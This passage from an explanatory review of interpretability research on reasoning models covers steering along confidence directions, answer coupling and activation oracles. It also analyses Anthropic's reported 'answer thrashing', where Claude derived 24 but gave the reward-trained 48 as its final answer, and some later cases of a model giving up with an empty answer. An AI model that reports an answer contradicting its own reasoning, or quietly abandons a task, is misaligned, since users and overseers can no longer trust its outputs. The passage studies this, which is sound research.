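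A model can also become less likely to write "Wait" and still keep reasoning. In Olmo 3, steering one token towards confidence reduced the chance of an immediate backtracking word from 86% to 38%, but the share of traces that finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens rose only from about 3% to 14%. Adding a confident sentence to the text, such as one announcing a final answer, raised that share to 19% while hardly changing the chance of a backtracking word.

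#### What happens to the rest of the trace?

The researchers then kept steering while the model continued from a proposal. The table shows the results for the confidence direction at each model's best strengths. A strength of 0.25 means that the added vector is a quarter as long as the average activation. The length and proposal figures cover only traces that continued from an earlier proposal, while the accuracy figures also include continuations from final proposals.

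| Model | Strength | Change in length (tokens) | Change in number of further proposals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| R1 Distill | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| Olmo 3 | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| R1 Distill | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 |

On average across the three models, steering towards confidence removed 1,323 tokens and 4.2 proposals, and steering away from it added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Stronger steering could greatly reduce accuracy, which fell by 41 points in Qwen3 at a strength of −0.5.

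Steering towards confidence lowered average accuracy only slightly, but it did more harm on the questions where backtracking is most useful. When Olmo 3 proposed a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly in at least one trace, it recovered and gave the right answer 16% of the time without steering, 11% when steered towards confidence, and 18% when steered away from it. Steering towards confidence also made Olmo 3 slightly less likely to abandon a right answer, so the two effects on average accuracy nearly cancelled out. The direction seems to make the model keep whatever answer it has.

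In normal use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will appear, so the researchers also steered whole traces at a low strength of 0.1.

| Model | Steering from the start: length | Accuracy (points) | Steering after 5,000 tokens: length | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | −15.2% | −2.3 | −7.1% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 | −8.4% | −0.4 | −3.0% | +0.4 |
| R1 Distill | −20.0% | −1.2 | −10.4% | −0.7 |

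Only Olmo 3's drop of 2.3 points was clearly larger than sampling noise. Its accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of only 30 competition mathematics problems, fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early steering makes the model too confident at steps where it still needs to backtrack, which would explain why waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy.

#### Does the model normally use the confidence direction?

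Without steering, something else may determine when the model stops. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measured how far each unsteered activation pointed along the directions, and correlated this with whether the proposal was the final one. The highest correlation possible with these data was 0.87.

| Correlation | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1 Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment direction with being the final proposal | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
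| Confidence direction with being the final proposal | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Stated confidence with being the final proposal | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Confidence direction with probability of backtracking | −0.68 | −0.60 | −0.46 |

In R1 Distill, the projection on the confidence direction did not correlate with commitment. Yet steering along this direction changed backtracking more in R1 Distill than in either of the other models. Steering along a direction can therefore strongly change a behaviour even when that direction is not what normally causes it.

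The projection in R1 Distill was related to backtracking but not to commitment. This may be because the projection is low at proposals before "Wait", high at other proposals in the middle of a trace, and in between at final proposals. If so, it would help predict the next word but not whether the model was about to stop.

Cheng and colleagues point out that Olmo 3 and Qwen3 went through reinforcement learning and R1 Distill didn't, so this training may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. Three models are too few to test that idea. The positive correlations in Olmo 3 and Qwen3 don't prove that the direction causes commitment in those models either, since they could result from something else, such as how much checking the model has already done. A better test would be to hold the projection at its average value throughout a trace. If the direction helps determine when the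 model stops, this should change its stopping points.

A model can also stop for reasons other than high confidence. Some unsteered traces ended with the model writing that it had spent long enough on the problem and would go with its current answer.

### How does an earlier answer affect the next one?

Once a model has given an answer, that answer becomes part of the text it reads. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied the effect on later answers in 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Each test paired two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured the shift in the second:

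coupling = log-odds of "yes" after "Yes" − log-odds of "yes" after "No"

For each question, Armstrong also subtracted the activation at an inserted "No" from the activation at an inserted "Yes", and averaged the differences to get one direction per model. Removing this direction across a band of layers left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction usually left nearly all of it.

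Armstrong calls this a commitment direction, but it may mostly represent the difference between "yes" and "no". The two conversations differ by only that word, so removing its average effect should give later layers nearly the same input from both. Removing it also changed some answers to questions asked on their own. Even with the least disruptive version of the method, three of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept only 60–78% of their original answers to these questions.

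In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a "Yes" to the first question made the model less likely to say "yes" to the second for most pairs. Some of these shifts are reasonable, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But the direction of the shift also depended on the instructions. In one Qwen3 model, the share of pairs that shifted in the same direction as the first answer rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told the model to act as an assistant instead of a survey respondent. Because Armstrong inserted the first answers, the model may have disagreed with many of them, so these shifts don't show that it had settled on an answer and was trying to stay consistent.

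## What was found inside Claude when it alternated between two answers?

While training Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model's written reasoning sometimes alternated between two answers to the same problem. Anthropic called this "answer thrashing" in the model's system card (February 2026), which describes the model's testing before release.

In the main example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. Its working reached the equation −½S = −12, which gives S = 24. The model repeatedly derived 24, but kept writing that the answer was 48 and then correcting itself, partly in capital letters. At one point it wrote that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, it derived 24 again and then gave 48 as the answer.

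The correct answer is 24, but the answer key used in training listed 48. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earn a high reward, and the faulty key rewarded the model for answering 48. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with a wrong key, and suggests that the model's memorised answer conflicted with its correct reasoning. This resembles a contradiction between prompt and memory, except that the model itself wrote the text that contradicted its memory.

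### Where did the 48 come from?

The number 48 is twice 24, and it's easy to leave out the factor of one half when calculating the area of a triangle. The model could therefore have reached 48 through a calculation error, without having memorised anything.

In Anthropic's attribution graph, the answer "48" traces back to a "say 48" feature that was already active during the problem statement, before the model had done any calculation. This timing is evidence against a simple slip, and a memorised answer would explain it well.

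The graph doesn't show that the wrong answer key created the feature. Researchers could test that by checking whether the feature was active on the same problem before the model had trained on it. The graph also explains only part of the later behaviour. By then the text contained "48" many times, and models tend to copy answers they have just read, so the earlier 48s may have contributed to some of the later ones.

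### What did the activation oracle add?

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about a model's instructions, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after a given point. In each case the oracle saw only the question and activations from the text.

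The researchers put a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt for each activation they wanted it to read. After the oracle's second layer, they changed the vector at that position to

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where h is the oracle's own activation and v is the one from the other model. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, then both v = (0, 2) and v = (0, 200) add (0, 5). The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its length. It could tell that an activation contains more of one component than another, but not whether both are strong or both are weak.

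When Anthropic applied an oracle to a token in the triangle problem, the oracle produced descriptions such as "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48." This agrees with the attribution graph, which comes from a quite different method.

However, oracles' descriptions are often made up. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tested an oracle on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. From a single token's activation, the oracle named the word correctly 46.6% of the time. The researchers also sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of cases, and the oracle was correct in 94.3% of those. Anthropic doesn't report how many of its oracle's descriptions mentioned 48, so it is hard to know how much to trust the one it quotes.

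Bauer and colleagues also warn about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activation and answers from that. An oracle that reconstructed the triangle problem and solved it correctly would have answered 24, so ordinary text inversion doesn't explain the result. But oracles are usually fine-tuned copies of the model they read, or of an earlier version of it. If Anthropic made this one from a version of Opus 4.6 that had already memorised 48, the oracle could have identified the problem from the activation and produced 48 from its own weights. The result would still be evidence of memorisation, but it wouldn't show that the activation contained the answer.

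In the secret-word test, Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by building the oracle from the original model, which had never learned the secret. Their oracle found the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A similar check would use an oracle that was never trained on the triangle problem.

### Panic, self-correction and frustration

Anthropic also found three sparse autoencoder features related to emotion or error that were active during thrashing.

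| Feature | During thrashing | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Panic and anxiety | Active on cases of thrashing | Active in many long reasoning traces with no expressed distress |
| Self-deprecating admission of a mistake, usually a slip in speech or typing | Active on many of the transcripts | Not reported |
| Frustration | Active on some of the transcripts | Active when the model was stuck on a hard problem |

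Anthropic estimates that the panic feature was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, after leaving out activations that seemed spurious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, reports thrashing in around 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% lower than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6. At most, then, about one in 15 of the episodes where the panic feature was active would have involved thrashing. The estimates are rough, but the feature is clearly a poor detector of two rival answers.

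The frustration feature was also active when Opus 4.6 tried to evaluate an integral and every method led back to the equation I = I, although the model had no second answer to alternate with. None of the three features favours 24 or 48, so they are evidence of how the model reacts to difficulty, not of what was competing.

In the follow-up on Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured when such signals appear. It built a direction for each emotion from activations on stories about characters feeling that emotion, then averaged each direction's strength over 40 examples of thrashing. The directions for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. The directions for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

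Because the change came with the first wrong answer, these emotion signals more likely resulted from the error than caused it. They may also partly reflect the angry text the model was writing. Anthropic notes that the directions respond to emotions in any character, including the user, and does not treat them as evidence for or against subjective experience.

Similar signals appeared in Mythos Preview during failures that involved no rival answers. In one case, a tool returned no output over 847 attempts, and the "desperate" direction gradually became more active. In another, the model tried to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved. The direction became less active when the model settled for proving a trivial case, then more active again when the model doubted that this would work. Here the direction seems to have become more active as failure looked more likely.

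Anthropic says it is uncertain whether the concept of welfare applies to Claude, but considers thrashing one of the more concerning behaviours it found. In an interview before release, one instance of Opus 4.6 said that, if it has experiences, knowing the right answer and being unable to act on it might be a bad one. Anthropic describes such interviews as an imperfect way to learn about a model's perspective.

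### Does this case pass the tests for conflict?

The transcript looks like a conflict, but the published evidence covers only one of the two answers.

| Test | Published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Both components are in the same activation | A "say 48" feature was active during the problem statement | A component for 24 in the same activation |
| The components have opposite effects | A path from this feature to the answer "48" | The feature's effect on 24, and the effects of a component for 24 |
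| Removing one helps the other | None for this transcript | The model's answer without the "say 48" feature |
| The effects exceed those of matched random directions | None for this transcript | A comparison with such directions |

The path to 48 is good evidence of one side of a conflict. There is no matching trace for 24, although the model clearly could calculate it. The push towards 24 may have arisen only after the model had done some algebra. If so, the activation just before the model writes its final answer would be a better place to look for both components than the problem statement.

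Alternating answers don't prove that both components are present at once. If 48 and 24 were equally likely every time the model was about to write one of them, random sampling would produce both. But the text would also alternate if the log-odds were 4 in favour of 48 after the words "The answer is" and 4 in favour of 24 after a line of algebra. The model would then write 48 about 98% of the time in the first context and 24 about 98% of the time in the second, and each activation might contain only one strong component.

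The transcript partly fits this second pattern. The model often wrote 24 after doing the algebra and 48 when announcing a final answer. But it also wrote "S = 48" right after an equation, and it sometimes stated that the answer was 24. Resampling the next number many times from each of these points would show whether the preference was nearly balanced or changed with the wording.

Removing the "say 48" feature would be the most useful next experiment. If the feature was suppressing a correct answer, the model should switch to 24. If the model still wrote 48, the number might have come from the earlier text or from another copy of the memorised answer. Removing the feature only at the problem statement, and then only at the final answer, would help distinguish these possibilities.

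### Did thrashing happen for other reasons?

Mythos Preview also thrashed over things with no answer key, such as variable names in code, so Anthropic revised its explanation. It now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour. A model could have a strong habit of following one variable name with a particular other name, even when the program needs a different one. The revised explanation still fits the "say 48" result, but the wrong answer key is now a special case.

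Mythos Preview usually recovered and completed the task, but occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. Giving up differs from the outcome in the triangle problem, where the model ended with the answer that training had rewarded. If a model abandons both candidates, its final answer doesn't show which one had more support.

Anthropic hadn't seen this kind of distressed behaviour in the pilot use of Opus 4.6 and didn't expect it to be common outside training. Something similar later occurred in deployed copies of another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that early prototypes of a safeguard that changed the model's capabilities while it was running caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic considered similar in kind to thrashing. The launched version did not increase apparent distress, and Anthropic has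 since replaced it with one that passes requests to a less capable model.

An outside change to a model can also produce this kind of failure, as in the safeguard case, so thrashing-like behaviour alone isn't good evidence of a memorised answer. Anthropic also tracked frustrated outbursts during the training of Mythos 5 and was still unsure of their root cause.

The summaries in two later system cards cover distress of all kinds, so they don't show whether thrashing became rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model's expressed emotion in training as neutral to mildly positive. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model expressed distress slightly less often in post-training than other recent models did.

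### An unspoken "BUT"

In the triangle problem, the model wrote its objections in the text. An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found signs of an objection that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not write down.

The researchers first asked the model to choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. When the model clearly preferred one outcome, they wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the other. They then used the Jacobian lens to read the activation immediately after "Option A" or "Option B".

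They compared this with three other ways of starting the reply:

- choosing the option that the model preferred;
- giving another person an obviously wrong preference, such as a campaigner against high living costs choosing higher food prices;
- stating a factual error, such as the wrong capital city.

The word "BUT", in capitals, was much stronger when the reply went against the model's own preference than in any of these controls or in the base model. The control with the preferred option makes it less likely that "BUT" just reflects a habit of mentioning the other side of a trade-off.

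Other words, including "false" and "despite", were common too, but they also appeared after factual errors and wrong preferences given for other people, in both the base and trained models. They seem to reflect a more general reaction to something out of place.

"BUT" was strongest when the reply began with the option the model didn't prefer, yet this was the condition where the model corrected itself least. It went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases and ended its turn in 11%. In the one remaining case, it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences. After a factual error or a wrong answer about someone else's preference, the model argued for the error only 3% of the time and otherwise nearly always corrected itself or stopped.

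This is evidence of an internal objection, but the "BUT" component could accompany an objection to either option, like the conflicting-evidence direction in U-Space, so it isn't a component for the rival option. To show a conflict between the two options, researchers would also need to find a component that favours the option the model originally preferred, and check that strengthening it makes the model change its answer.
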